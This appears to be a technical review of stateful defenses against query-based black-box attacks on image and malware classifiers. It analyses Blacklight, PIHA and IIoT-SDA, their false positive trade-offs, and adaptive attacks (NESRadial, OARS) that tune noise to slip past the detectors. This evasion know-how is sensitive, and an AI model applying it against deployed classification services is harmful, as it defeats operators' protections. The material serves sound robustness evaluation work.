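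They failed because Chen and colleagues had trained the similarity encoder on the same eight transformations, so it placed a picture and its brightened copy close together. A simpler detector that compared pixels directly raised 60 alarms against the strong brightness changes, while the encoder raised 481.

The learned transformation came from an auto-encoder, a neural network that normally reproduces its input. Chen and colleagues trained it to produce versions of an image that keep the same label but lie far apart in pixel distance. It was the best form of blinding they found, but it targeted pixel distance, which the detector does not use. For future work, they suggest training it against an imitation of the similarity encoder.

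Blinding can also disrupt the attack it is supposed to help. Random brightness changes cut the Boundary attack's success rate from 100% to 2%. The attack sets its step size from recent answers, and the changes made those answers a misleading guide to the boundary, so the steps shrank too early.

### Blacklight's countermeasure tests

Li and colleagues tried a wider range of countermeasures, adding Gaussian noise to each query or shifting, rotating and zooming the image. They ran each combination 20 times on CIFAR-10. Without any defense, score-based NES succeeded in 85% of runs with the weakest noise (a standard deviation of 0.0001), 15% at 0.005 and none at 0.05. Blacklight detected every attack that would have succeeded without it.

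They also varied a parameter they call the learning rate, which they say controls the difference between adjacent queries during gradient estimation. As they raised it more than 1,000-fold for NES, the attack's success rate fell to zero while the detection rate stayed at 100%.

Li and colleagues' strongest countermeasure was a "guided transformation" by an attacker who knows the quantization step, the window length and the distance the window moves. The attacker changes at least one pixel value in every window by a full quantization step, so that every segment gets a new hash. These queries evaded detection, but no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. They explain that the changes were too large for the model's answers to be useful, so the search wandered at random.

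This attacker changed more than necessary, since changing somewhat more than half of the segments is usually enough to avoid a collision. Changing one value in 20 by 50 brightness steps gives a root-mean-square change of 50/√20 ≈ 11 steps, or 0.044 on the 0-to-1 scale. By the earlier estimate, random noise at σ = 0.01, less than a quarter as strong, already changes more than half of the segments.

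Li and colleagues also simulated attackers who need very few queries. Their "perfect-gradient" test counts each step of a white-box attack as one query, as if the attacker could work out the exact gradient from a single answer. Blacklight detected all of the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attacks, which took 6.3 queries on average, and 81% of the projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks, which took 3.1. The test covers an extremely efficient attacker, but not one who spaces out the queries to avoid collisions.

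Several of these tests report whether Blacklight detected the attack, not whether it stopped the attack. An attack counts as detected if Blacklight flags at least one query before the attack finishes. But Blacklight only rejects the flagged query, so the attacker loses one answer and can continue. If each query independently has a 2.4% chance of colliding, an attack of 200 queries has a 99% chance of at least one collision, but the attacker still receives about 195 answers.

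*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) scores attacks the same way. It adds Gaussian noise to the search direction of a hard-label attack to avoid collisions in Blacklight, and counts the attack as a failure as soon as it triggers the detection threshold. This rule suits a service that permanently bans an account at the first collision, but it overstates the defense's robustness when the service only rejects queries.

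### NES with a different noise level

In the March 2023 first version of their paper, Feng and colleagues ran ordinary untargeted NES against Blacklight and changed only the noise level σ. They attacked 500 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet images. The defended classifiers' natural accuracy, measured with a slightly stricter threshold, was about 92% on CIFAR-10 and 78% on ImageNet.

| Noise level σ | Accuracy under attack, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy under attack, ImageNet |
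|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 82.2% | 73% |
| 0.005 | 70.4% | 23% |
| 0.01 | 6.4% | 28% |
| 0.05 | 6.8% | 50% |

At σ = 0.001, Blacklight looks strong on both datasets. Increasing the noise tenfold removes nearly all of the protection on CIFAR-10 and most of it on ImageNet. The attack has no new component and uses no knowledge of the salts or the fingerprints. Even at σ = 0.001, it succeeded on some images, although Li and colleagues had reported no successes. Their attacks were targeted and therefore harder, which probably explains much of the difference.

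Among the CIFAR-10 attacks that succeeded, 95.6% of queries collided at σ = 0.001 and only 2.4% at σ = 0.01. Collisions ruin the gradient estimate by leaving too few answers to average. For a perfectly linear classifier with d input values, an estimate from n random directions has a cosine similarity with the true gradient of about

√(n/(n + d))

A cosine similarity of 1 would mean that the estimated gradient points in exactly the same direction as the true gradient. With d = 3,072 input dimensions, an estimate from 100 answered queries has a similarity of about 0.18. If 96 of the 100 queries collide, an estimate from the remaining four has a similarity of about 0.04, so each attack step is close to random.

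Too much noise causes a different error, because real classifiers are not linear. For a pair of queries on opposite sides of x,

[p(x + σu) − p(x − σu)]/2σ = ∇p(x)·u + (σ²/6)p‴ + …

where p‴ is the third derivative of the score along u. The first term on the right is the slope that the attacker wants, and the second is an error that grows with σ². Going from 0.01 to 0.05 makes this error 25 times larger. At 0.05 the noise is as strong as the whole perturbation that Li and colleagues allow in the finished adversarial example.

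The best σ is therefore large enough to avoid collisions but small enough to keep the estimate accurate. The ImageNet results show both effects, with accuracy lowest at σ = 0.005 and rising to 50% at 0.05. With only 100 images, the difference between 23% and 28% could easily be chance. On CIFAR-10, the results at 0.01 and 0.05 differ by two images out of 500, so the experiment shows little harm from strong noise.

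The best σ also depends on the defense's settings. Blacklight uses longer windows for ImageNet than for CIFAR-10, and a longer window is more likely to contain a value that crosses a quantization boundary. The earlier calculation puts the end of collisions at about σ = 0.008 for CIFAR-10 and about 0.003 for ImageNet, which fits the result that 0.005 worked well on ImageNet and poorly on CIFAR-10. A tester who tuned σ on one dataset and reused it on the other could miss most of the weakness.

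Li and colleagues had also used strong Gaussian noise, but as a form of blinding. Suppose the attacker queries x + σu and disguises it with extra noise ρv. If g is the gradient, the score is approximately

p(x + σu + ρv) ≈ p(x) + σ(g·u) + ρ(g·v)

The attacker wants the term with u. With blinding, the attacker ignores v when using the answer, so the last term becomes an error. With σ = 0.001 and ρ = 0.05, this error is typically 50 times larger than the signal. Raising σ makes the signal larger. An attacker who recorded v and used σu + ρv as the search direction would be running NES with more noise.

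Query blinding with fixed transformations mostly failed for this reason and because the attacker chose their strength in advance. A weak transformation leaves the queries close enough to collide, while a strong one makes the answers misleading. Feng and colleagues describe the same trade-off. The attacks were adaptive in that their designers knew about the defense, but their failure is little evidence that the defense would stop an attacker who chose a better noise level. A weak adaptive attack can therefore give more false assurance than an unmodified one, because readers assume it already covered the obvious countermeasures.

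### How to recognize a badly tuned attack

The simplest check is to run the attack with the same settings and the defense switched off. If the attack still fails, its failure against the defense is no evidence that the query store works. In Li and colleagues' tests, label-only NES succeeded on 0% of MNIST's handwritten digits with Blacklight and only 1% without it. HopSkipJump's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 100% without Blacklight to 0% with it, which is much better evidence that Blacklight stopped that version of the attack.

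If the attack works on the undefended classifier, the share of rejected queries helps locate the problem. When the defense rejects nearly every query, the attacker learns almost nothing about the classifier and needs to spread the queries out. When few queries collide but the search still makes no progress, as with the guided transformation, the attacker is getting answers that aren't useful. The tester can then try weaker noise or average more answers. These signs are easy to record and resemble the "passive" indicators of a failed evaluation that *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) mentions.

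A tester who has the model's weights can also compute the true gradient and compare it with the attacker's estimate. The attack is still black-box because the tester uses the weights only to diagnose it. A cosine similarity far below √(n/(n + d)), where n is the number of answered queries, suggests that the noise is too strong or that the blinding is distorting the answers. If the similarity is close to that value but n is small, collisions are the more likely cause.

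Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with the simplest attack and adding parts only when it fails, because it is easier to see why a simple attack fails. For NES, this means varying σ before adding transformations or a learned blinding function. The range of σ should be wide enough that the attack does worse on both sides of the best value.

The spacing between the tested values of σ also matters, since accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 70.4% to 6.4% when σ rose from 0.005 to 0.01. When Feng and colleagues raised Blacklight's threshold to τ = 0.7, the best of three fixed noise levels still left 66.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while an attack that tuned its noise automatically reduced it to 10%. The tester should also plot the success rate against the number of queries. If the rate is still rising when the query budget runs out, the attack may need more queries.

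## Setting the rejection threshold before the test

A defense that rejects every query has an attack success rate of zero, but it is useless because ordinary users get no answers. Raising τ moves a stateful defense toward this extreme, so a robust accuracy figure means little without the false positive rate at the same τ. If a designer measures natural accuracy at a low τ and robustness at a high one, no single system achieves both results.

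Feng and colleagues describe the effect of τ with two probabilities. The detection rate is the chance that a noisy copy of a stored image collides with it:

detection rate = P[dist(h(x + σu), h(x)) < τ]

The pairwise false positive rate α is the chance that two unrelated ordinary queries, x and v, collide:

α = P[dist(h(v), h(x)) < τ]

Here u is Gaussian noise and dist is the defense's own distance measure. Raising τ increases both probabilities.

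### How false positives grow with the store

The defense compares each new query with the whole store, so even a tiny α adds up. If each of N stored queries has an independent chance α of colliding with a new one, the new query gets through with probability (1 − α)^N. Feng and colleagues therefore model natural accuracy as

Acc = (1 − α)^N × base accuracy

The base accuracy is the classifier's accuracy without the defense, and a rejected query counts as a wrong answer. Suppose α is one in ten million and the store holds a million queries. Then (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.905, and a base accuracy of 91.7% falls to about 83%. With ten million stored queries it falls to 34%, and with a hundred million the defense rejects almost everything. Feng and colleagues point out that a service such as Facebook can receive hundreds of millions of image queries per day.

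These figures apply to the last query before the operator clears the store. The store is nearly empty for early queries, so accuracy averages about 87% over the first million.

The model assumes that every ordinary query has the same chance of colliding with each stored one, but real images differ. If α is 10⁻⁵ for 1% of images and zero for the rest, the average is still 10⁻⁷. With a million stored queries, the defense rejects nearly all of that 1% and nothing else. Accuracy falls only to about 91%, but the few users who send those images have almost every query rejected.

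The model's estimates can also be too optimistic, because they assume that a new query is unrelated to the stored ones. But people resend a photograph when an app is slow, and many people upload the same news picture. Identical images have identical features, so in a store shared by all users they collide at any τ above zero.

Account bans need a lower false positive rate than rejections. If each ordinary query has an independent 0.1% chance of triggering a ban, an honest user who sends 1,000 queries has a 63% chance of being banned.

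### Blacklight with a stricter threshold

In the March 2023 version of their paper, Feng and colleagues raised Blacklight's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7. Natural accuracy fell from 91.7% to 91.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 78.3% to 78.1% on ImageNet, so they judged the change safe. A threshold of 0.9 reduced accuracy substantially. In the later version, they tested the change from 0.5 to 0.7 on about a million images from Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. The false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, an effect they called drastic.

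Both results can be correct, because a larger store gives each query more chances to collide. If each picture was compared with about a million others, a rejection rate of 0.9% corresponds to an α of about 9 × 10⁻⁹. If the store held only the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the same α would give a rejection rate of about 0.009%, too low to show up in an accuracy rounded to a tenth of a point. Even with a million stored queries, the stricter threshold lowers accuracy by only about 0.6 points. With a hundred million, however, the model predicts that Blacklight would reject 18% of ordinary queries at τ = 0.5 and 59% at τ = 0.7.

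Li and colleagues give a different figure for the same setting. In their count of matching hashes, raising τ from 0.5 to 0.7 means lowering the limit from 25 shared hashes to 15. They report that this change raised false positives on CIFAR-10 from 0.0% to 0.74%. That should have lowered accuracy by about 0.7 points, but Feng and colleagues measured a drop of only 0.1 points. The two groups probably used different query streams or store sizes, and false positive rates are hard to compare unless both are stated.

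Li and colleagues' analysis of the fingerprints helps explain why the threshold matters so much. Suppose two ordinary CIFAR-10 images share 20% of their segments, perhaps because both have a plain background. On average, about 10 of the 50 hashes in a fingerprint then come from shared segments. In the analysis, the upper bound on the chance of a collision is less than one in a million at τ = 0.5 but 3% at τ = 0.7.

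Feng and colleagues also built a neural-hash variant of Blacklight. They trained a new feature extractor with SimCLR, which teaches a network to place altered versions of an image close together. They then multiplied the extractor's output by a random matrix to produce a hash, so the variant kept Blacklight's fast lookup. The table shows the accuracy both variants kept when Feng and colleagues repeated their unmodified NES test.

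| Dataset | Variant, τ = 0.7 | Natural accuracy | σ = 0.005 | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Pixel hashes | 91.6% | 80.0% | 76.8% | 68.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Neural hash | 91.7% | 76.4% | 75.0% | 60.8% |
| ImageNet | Pixel hashes | 78.1% | 37% | 31% | 48% |
| ImageNet | Neural hash | 77.7% | 72% | 75% | 68% |

At the default threshold, the lowest accuracies were 6.4% on CIFAR-10 and 23% on ImageNet. Both variants therefore look like large improvements on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the stricter threshold alone helps little.

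Much of this follows from the earlier estimate of how noise changes the hashes. At τ = 0.7, the attacker has to change about 70% of the segments instead of half. The noise level at which collisions stop rises from about 0.008 to 0.014 on CIFAR-10, and from about 0.003 to 0.006 on ImageNet. So NES at σ = 0.01 now collides on CIFAR-10 but still avoids most collisions on ImageNet.

Noise at σ = 0.05 is strong enough to avoid collisions at either threshold, so the CIFAR-10 result at that setting needs another explanation, which may be the step size. NES also queries the image after each step, and a step of 0.01 in every pixel value would leave about 18 of the 50 hashes unchanged. That is enough for a collision at τ = 0.7 but not at τ = 0.5. If so, the stricter threshold helped mainly because the attack used a fixed step size, which an attacker could easily change. Attacks that adapt to the threshold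 did far better against the stricter setting.

The neural hash's advantage on ImageNet is also hard to interpret. Both variants use τ = 0.7, but they measure distance on different features, so the same threshold does not make them equally strict. The neural hash lowered natural accuracy on ImageNet by 0.6 points, compared with 0.2 for the pixel hashes, so it probably rejected more ordinary queries. A fair comparison would set τ separately for each variant so that both have the same false positive rate.

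### A theorem about the trade-off

The March version also contains a theorem that limits how well any stateful defense can combine a high detection rate with a low α. It describes the feature extractor with two numbers. The expansion E is the largest ratio of feature distance to image distance over all pairs of images, and the contraction C is the largest ratio of image distance to feature distance. If M is the average normalized ℓ2 distance between ordinary images and d is the number of pixel values, then

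detection rate × (1 − dα) ≤ (√e · M · E · C / σ)^d

A good extractor keeps attack queries close together and ordinary images far apart. An extractor that treats all distances alike can do this only if the attacker's noise is small compared with the distance between ordinary images.

For CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, the theorem allows every combination of detection and false positives at the plausible values M = 0.3 and σ = 0.01. The product E · C is at least 1, because the two ratios are reciprocals for any pair of images. The term in brackets is therefore at least 1.65 × 0.3/0.01 ≈ 49, and raising it to the power 3,072 gives a number with more than 5,000 digits, while the left side can never exceed 1. The bound could exclude something only at σ above 0.49, where the noise would overwhelm the picture.

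Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, published a different bound at a workshop in July. They assume that the extractor never stretches a distance by more than a factor K_U or shrinks it below a factor K_L:

K_L‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≤ K_U‖x₁ − x₂‖

The proof has two steps. If α is small, τ can't be much larger than K_U times the average distance between ordinary images. And a noisy copy can collide only if the noise is no longer than τ/K_L. Together these give

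detection rate ≤ P[‖u‖ ≤ (K_U/K_L) · (M√d/σ) / (1 − α)]

where u is a Gaussian vector with d entries of standard deviation 1. Its length is almost always close to √3,072 ≈ 55. With the same values of M and σ, the limit on the right is at least 1,660, so the probability is practically 1 and this bound excludes nothing either. Even with the smallest possible ratio, K_U/K_L = 1, it starts to matter only at σ of about 0.3.

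The July bound also barely depends on the false positive rate α. Reducing α from 1% to zero changes the limit on the noise by only 1%, but a large service needs to distinguish between rates such as 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹.

The assumption about K_L is also a problem, because a continuous encoder that turns 3,072 pixel values into 256 numbers must give some pairs of different images the same features, which makes K_L zero. Hashes also give different images the same features whenever the change between them is too small to cross a quantization boundary. The ratio K_U/K_L is then infinite, and the bound is uninformative at every noise level.

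Hooda and colleagues also analyze a simpler extractor that rounds each pixel value to the nearest whole number and reports a collision only if all the rounded values match. Their formula uses the probability that noise pushes every pixel value across a rounding boundary, but one crossing is enough to avoid a collision. With the corrected probability, for 3,072 values and noise of 0.15 on the pixel-value scale, the detection rate is at most about 7% when false positives are rare, while the published formula gives a limit of almost 100%.

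Their measurements are better evidence of a trade-off than the theorems. They varied τ for Blacklight and PIHA, measuring false positives on up to a million images and detection on noisy copies of 100 images. For both defenses, a higher detection rate always required more false positives, and stronger noise made the trade-off worse. At equal false positive rates, PIHA detected more queries than Blacklight on Tiny Images, but both did poorly on ImageNet once the noise level σ exceeded 0.01.

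The paper presents PIHA's better results as support for the theorem, because PIHA's distance ratios varied more widely in a sample of 10,000 pairs of images and noisy copies. This support is weak because K_U and K_L describe the most extreme pairs, which the sample may not include. A larger ratio also only raises an upper limit, which doesn't imply that the defense detects more.

### Ordinary queries that look alike

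Both α and the theorems are based on the assumption that ordinary images are unrelated, but some honest users send streams of nearly identical pictures. *Query Provenance Analysis* calls pairwise comparison unstable because of the false positives these streams cause.

Lee and colleagues tested Blacklight on 100 sequences of each type, each 50 queries long. They also tuned Blacklight's parameters by grid search to classify as many sequences correctly as possible. The table gives the number of sequences flagged.

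| Type of sequence | CIFAR-10, default | CIFAR-10, tuned | ImageNet, default | ImageNet, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack queries | 100 | 53 | 100 | 41 |
| Randomly chosen images | 0 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Noisy copies of one image | 97 | 0 | 76 | 0 |
| Successive camera stills | 100 | 0 | 96 | 0 |

Tuning removed every false alarm but also let about half of the attacks through, partly because 300 of the 400 sequences were benign. A defense that never flagged anything would have scored 75%, so the scoring strongly favored avoiding false alarms.

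Noisy copies also may not belong among the benign sequences. Lee and colleagues included them because an attacker might send such copies to overwhelm a similarity detector. But NES estimates gradients from the same kind of queries, so a defense tuned to accept noisy copies may also accept the attack.

Lee and colleagues' own defense adds a second check. When it finds a group of similar queries, it tests whether the classifier's scores for successive queries are correlated, as they tend to be when each query depends on earlier answers. The defense flagged all 100 attack sequences and none of the 300 benign ones on both datasets. However, the five attacks they used did not include NES, in which the noisy copies within one gradient estimate do not depend on each other's answers. The second check has its own threshold, which a tester needs to fix along with τ.

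The definition of the false positive rate matters too. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues define it as the share of flagged queries that are benign. If a defense flags 1,000 attack queries and 400 of 7,000 benign ones, that share is 29%, while the usual false positive rate is 5.7%. They define the true positive rate as the share of flagged queries that are attacks, so the two rates should add to 100%. Their results for Blacklight on CIFAR-10 include pairs such as 100% and 28%, so at least one definition does not match the numbers.

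Each camera still collides with the one just before it, so a larger store is not the main problem for these images. If such cameras send 1% of a service's traffic and the defense rejects nearly all of their queries, the overall false positive rate is about 1% even when no other user is affected. A separate rate for each type of user would show that the false positives are concentrated among the cameras.

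### Choosing the setting

A tester can fix the defense's setting in five steps before running the final attacks.

1. Choose a benign stream that resembles the service's real traffic, including repeated uploads and naturally similar sequences in realistic proportions. Keep its images separate from those used in the attacks.
2. Set the store size to the largest number of queries the service holds before clearing the store, and fill the store with benign queries before measuring anything. If there are too few images, estimate the rate from a smaller store and extrapolate, as Hooda and colleagues did for PIHA on ImageNet with 100,000 images.
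3. Set the highest acceptable false positive rate, and measure it on enough queries. A rate of 0.2% produces only about 20 false alarms in 10,000 queries, which leaves a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.12% to 0.31%.
4. For each candidate setting of the feature extractor, raise τ until the false positive rate reaches the limit. Feng and colleagues did this in their later paper when they varied Blacklight's window length and quantization step, resetting τ each time to keep false positives at 0.2%. If two defenses run together and either can reject a query, the limit applies to their combined rejections.
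5. Attack each candidate on a separate set of images, retuning the attack every time, and keep the setting that leaves the attacker the lowest success rate. Unmodified NES is too weak a test for this choice. The chosen setting then stays fixed for the final test on new images.

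## Building an adaptive score-based attack

Retuning an attack by hand for every candidate setting is slow and error-prone. Feng and colleagues automated this by using the defense's refusals to find the weakest noise that usually avoids a refusal. Their method doesn't require knowing the feature extractor or τ.

The method relies on the defense checking each query separately against a fixed threshold. *Query Provenance Analysis* identifies this as the main weakness of Blacklight and PIHA, because an attacker can measure the threshold and stay just outside it.

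### Avoiding collisions while keeping answers useful

An adaptive attack needs queries that are far enough from earlier ones to get answers but close enough to the current image for the answers to be useful. If c(σ) is the share of noisy copies that the defense refuses at noise level σ, the attacker looks for

σ* = the smallest σ for which c(σ) ≤ c_max

where c_max is the highest refusal rate the attacker will accept. A low c_max requires stronger noise, while a high one leaves fewer answers to average. By the earlier formula for a linear classifier, 100 answered queries on a CIFAR-10 image give a gradient estimate with a cosine similarity of 0.18 to the true gradient. If the defense refuses half of them, the similarity falls to 0.13, so moderate collision rates are tolerable.

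Looking for the smallest acceptable σ makes sense if stronger noise makes the answers less useful. Hooda and colleagues tested this by following gradients estimated at different noise levels, and found that those estimated with stronger noise raised the classifier's loss less.

The theorem they offer to explain this result is wrong as stated. It considers k random noise patterns of strength σ, stacked as the rows of a matrix G, and the true gradient ∇. For any error δ between 0 and 1, it says that the length of G∇ is within a factor of 1 ± δ of the length of ∇ with probability at least

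1 − 2 exp(−k − (1 + δ)/(2σ²))

With k = 100 and σ = 0.01, this probability is practically 1. But G∇ is then about σ√k = 0.1 times as long as ∇, well outside the stated range for δ = 0.5. Strong noise does harm because of the classifier's curvature, so the harm varies between classifiers and has to be measured.

### NESRadial

Feng and colleagues' first adaptive attack, NESRadial, appeared in the March 2023 version of their paper. It is a version of NES that sets the noise level and step size automatically.

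1. **Find the noise level.** Run a binary search for the smallest σ at which the defense accepts enough noisy copies of the current image.
2. **Estimate the gradient.** Query noisy copies at that σ and average the noise patterns as in ordinary NES.
3. **Take a step.** Move along the estimated gradient, and double the step size if the defense repeatedly rejects the new image.

One number, σ, is enough to control the distance because random noise in many dimensions has almost the same length every time. For a CIFAR-10 image, the length is close to σ√3,072 ≈ 55σ and typically varies by about 1% between copies.

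The search covers noise levels from 0.001 to 0.5 in 10 steps, with 20 noisy copies at each step, so it takes 200 queries. The example below assumes that collisions drop to an acceptable rate at σ = 0.014, the earlier estimate for Blacklight on CIFAR-10 at τ = 0.7.

| Step | σ tested | Too many refusals? | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2505 | No | 0.0010–0.2505 |
| 2 | 0.1258 | No | 0.0010–0.1258 |
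| 3 | 0.0634 | No | 0.0010–0.0634 |
| 4 | 0.0322 | No | 0.0010–0.0322 |
| 5 | 0.0166 | No | 0.0010–0.0166 |
| 6 | 0.0088 | Yes | 0.0088–0.0166 |
| 7 | 0.0127 | Yes | 0.0127–0.0166 |
| 8 | 0.0146 | No | 0.0127–0.0146 |
| 9 | 0.0137 | Yes | 0.0137–0.0146 |
| 10 | 0.0142 | No | 0.0137–0.0142 |

The attacker uses the upper end of the final range, σ = 0.0142. With only 20 copies per step, the measured refusal rate is rough, and chance could change some of the last decisions. This has little effect because the noise levels still in question by then differ by less than 0.004.

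The first three steps of the search test noise stronger than the whole perturbation budget of 0.05. Starting from an upper limit of 0.05 would give about the same precision in seven steps and save 60 queries. But if the defense refused too many copies at every step, the search would return an untested upper limit, so a tester should check that the defense answers queries at the final σ.

A tester who knows the defense's design can also run the search offline on a private copy, which uses none of the query budget. The value found offline should work against the real service because Blacklight's secret salts determine the individual hash values but hardly affect how many hashes change at a given noise level.

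The step size needs adjusting because the image reached after each step can collide too. At τ = 0.7, this probably happens after a step of 0.01. Doubling the step once to 0.02 avoids the collision, since only about 6 of Blacklight's 50 hashes then stay unchanged. The paper's text and pseudocode give different conditions for doubling the step. The rule above follows the text, which makes more sense because a longer step moves the new image away from the stored queries.

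Feng and colleagues ran NESRadial against the two stricter variants of Blacklight, one with the original pixel hashes and one with a neural hash, both at τ = 0.7. The table compares accuracy after NESRadial with the lowest accuracy after NES at any of the three fixed noise levels.

| Dataset | Variant | Natural accuracy | NES, best fixed σ | NESRadial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Pixel hashes | 91.6% | 68.0% | 10% |
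| CIFAR-10 | Neural hash | 91.7% | 60.8% | 11% |
| ImageNet | Pixel hashes | 78.1% | 31% | 8% |
| ImageNet | Neural hash | 77.7% | 68% | 44% |

Nearly all of the protection that the stricter threshold seemed to give CIFAR-10 disappeared once the attack chose its own noise level and step size. The adjustable step size probably explains part of the difference, because the earlier fixed noise levels included σ = 0.01 and σ = 0.05, which are on either side of the estimated best value.

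The neural hash kept 44% accuracy on ImageNet. With 100 images, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 34% to 54%, so its advantage over the pixel hashes is too large to be chance. The neural hash may force the attacker to use noise too strong for a good gradient estimate, or the attack may need more queries or another way of choosing its steps. Comparing the estimated gradient with the true one would help distinguish these explanations.

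### Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling

Feng and colleagues generalized the idea in the later version of their paper, published at the ACM CCS conference in 2023, and called the method Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS). The oracle is the defense, which reveals whether each query collides. Rejection sampling is a standard statistical technique of drawing samples from a convenient distribution and discarding the unsuitable ones.

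Here the convenient distribution, called the proposal distribution, describes how the attack generates its queries. It has a tunable parameter θ, such as the noise level in NES. OARS works in two stages.

To adapt θ, the attacker sets lower and upper bounds and sends a batch of queries generated at the midpoint. If the share of refused queries exceeds the refusal limit, the search continues in the upper half of the range, and otherwise in the lower half. After a fixed number of steps, the attacker uses the upper end of the remaining range.

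**Resample.** The attacker runs the attack with the tuned θ. Whenever the defense refuses a query, the attacker discards it and draws another, up to a fixed number of tries. If fewer queries than planned get answers, the attacker estimates the gradient from those that did, as long as there is at least one.

The tuning stage lowers the collision rate enough for the resampling stage to replace a lost answer in a few tries. Replacing one takes 1.25 tries on average at a collision rate of 20%, but 25 at 96%, which is close to the rate for default NES on CIFAR-10.

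The binary search assumes that collisions become less common as θ grows. This holds for random noise against Blacklight, but not for every parameter. If an attacker rotates an image by a growing angle, collisions become less common at first but return as the angle nears 360°, which restores the original image. Before relying on the search, a tester can plot the refusal rate over a coarse grid of θ values to check whether it falls steadily.

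The refusal rate can also rise during the attack, because the defense stores every query, including those from the search. Two noisy copies of x are typically √2 times as far from each other as from x, so noise that avoids a collision with x usually avoids one between two copies. But the defense compares each new copy with more stored queries than the last, so the chance of at least one collision grows. A rate measured on 20 copies may therefore underestimate the rate for a batch of several hundred, and the attacker may have to repeat the search once refusals become common.

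### Applying OARS to NES and Square

OARS-NES tunes two parameters. The first is σ, the strength of the Gaussian noise used as the proposal distribution for estimating the gradient, as in NESRadial. The second is the step size λ, which lies between 0 and the perturbation budget ε.

The attacker cannot know the gradient's direction before estimating it, so they search for λ using random directions, either adding λ to each pixel value or subtracting it, with equal probability. These random patterns are a good substitute for a real NES step, which also moves every pixel value up or down by λ, depending on the sign of the estimated gradient. If the defense rejects a real step, the attacker tries again along a different gradient direction.

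A λ tuned at the start can become too small later. When a pixel value has already moved by ε, projection cancels any further movement in the same direction. Late in the attack, a step may therefore change far fewer values than it did during tuning, so the new image is more likely to collide.

Square has no gradient estimate, so OARS-Square tunes only the step. Changing one square usually leaves most of the image unchanged, and the change inside it is already at its maximum size. Feng and colleagues therefore tune the number of squares changed at once. Suppose one square alters a tenth of Blacklight's segments. Then m squares at random positions alter about 1 − 0.9^m of them, and it takes seven squares to alter more than half. As the attack moves to smaller squares, each one alters fewer segments, so the attacker repeats the search for every new size.

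Changing seven squares at once makes the search less precise because the attacker sees only their combined effect. One square may lower the true class's margin while the other six raise it. OARS-Square therefore gives up some of Square's efficiency to get its queries answered.

### Results against three defenses

Feng and colleagues tested the attacks on Blacklight, PIHA and IIoT-SDA at their default settings. They used CIFAR-10, ImageNet, CelebaHQ (a set of face photographs with 307 identities as classes) and a collection of industrial malware. Each test used 100 inputs and a query budget of 100,000, with ε = 0.05 for images and 0.2 for malware. They ran NES as a targeted attack and Square as an untargeted one.

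The table compares the success rate of each full attack with those of three simpler versions. The unmodified attack used its usual settings. The blinded attack also randomly rotated each query by up to 10° and shifted and zoomed it by up to 10% each. The resample-only attack replaced refused queries but did not tune its parameters. The last column gives the average number of queries in successful runs of the full attack.

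| Defense and dataset | Attack | Unmodified | Blinded | Resample only | Adapt and resample | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | NES | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99% | 1,540 |
| | Square | 0% | 33% | 0% | 93% | 218 |
| Blacklight, ImageNet | NES | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10,551 |
| | Square | 0% | 25% | 0% | 84% | 173 |
| Blacklight, CelebaHQ | NES | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 7,719 |
| | Square | 0% | 14% | 0% | 96% | 211 |
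| PIHA, CIFAR-10 | NES | 0% | 0% | 2% | 83% | 1,646 |
| | Square | 29% | 35% | 90% | 99% | 191 |
| PIHA, ImageNet | NES | 14% | 0% | 34% | 92% | 8,578 |
| | Square | 28% | 22% | 34% | 87% | 203 |
| PIHA, CelebaHQ | NES | 39% | 0% | 74% | 97% | 7,205 |
| | Square | 23% | 0% | 33% | 100% | 227 |
| IIoT-SDA, malware | NES | 10% | 4% | 10% | 97% | 3,924 |
| | Square | 57% | 14% | 97% | 100% | 615 |

Resampling alone did not help either attack against Blacklight. At NES's default noise level, nearly every replacement also collides, and a single square leaves too many hashes unchanged to avoid a collision, wherever it is placed. Adding the search for better parameters raised NES's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 0% to 99%.

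Resampling alone did much better against PIHA and IIoT-SDA. It raised Square's success rate from 29% to 90% on PIHA with CIFAR-10, and from 57% to 97% on the malware classifier. Evidently only some squares collide with these defenses, so trying another often works. Against PIHA, unmodified NES succeeded on 39% of the CelebaHQ images, in an average of 7,894 queries without a collision. According to Hooda and colleagues, PIHA keeps only the hue of each pixel and records how the hues of neighboring blocks compare. In an evenly colored part of a face, faint noise may be enough to change these comparisons.

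The unmodified and blinded attacks stopped at their first collision, although all three defenses only reject the query and let the attacker continue. These two columns therefore show how often an attack succeeds without a rejected query. An attacker who ignored rejections would probably succeed more often, so part of the gain from resampling may come simply from continuing after a rejection.

The table also has no column for tuning without resampling. The March tests partly fill this gap, since untargeted NES with σ fixed at 0.01 reduced accuracy on default Blacklight to 6.4% on CIFAR-10. That attack didn't replace refused queries, so for NES on CIFAR-10, most of the attack's success comes from a suitable noise level.

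The blinded version of Square looks fairly successful against Blacklight, but its successful runs took an average of two queries, so most of that success came from Square's initial stripes, before any real search began. Blinding made resampling less effective in many of the tests, because resampling does not correct the misleading answers that blinding causes. For NES against PIHA on CelebaHQ, the success rate was 74% with resampling alone and 0% when blinding was added.

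For each combination of defense and dataset, the better of the two full attacks succeeded on at least 92% of inputs. With 100 inputs, small differences in the table mean little, since a measured rate of 83% has a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 90%. The results also don't show whether NES or Square is the stronger attack, because NES was given a harder, targeted task.

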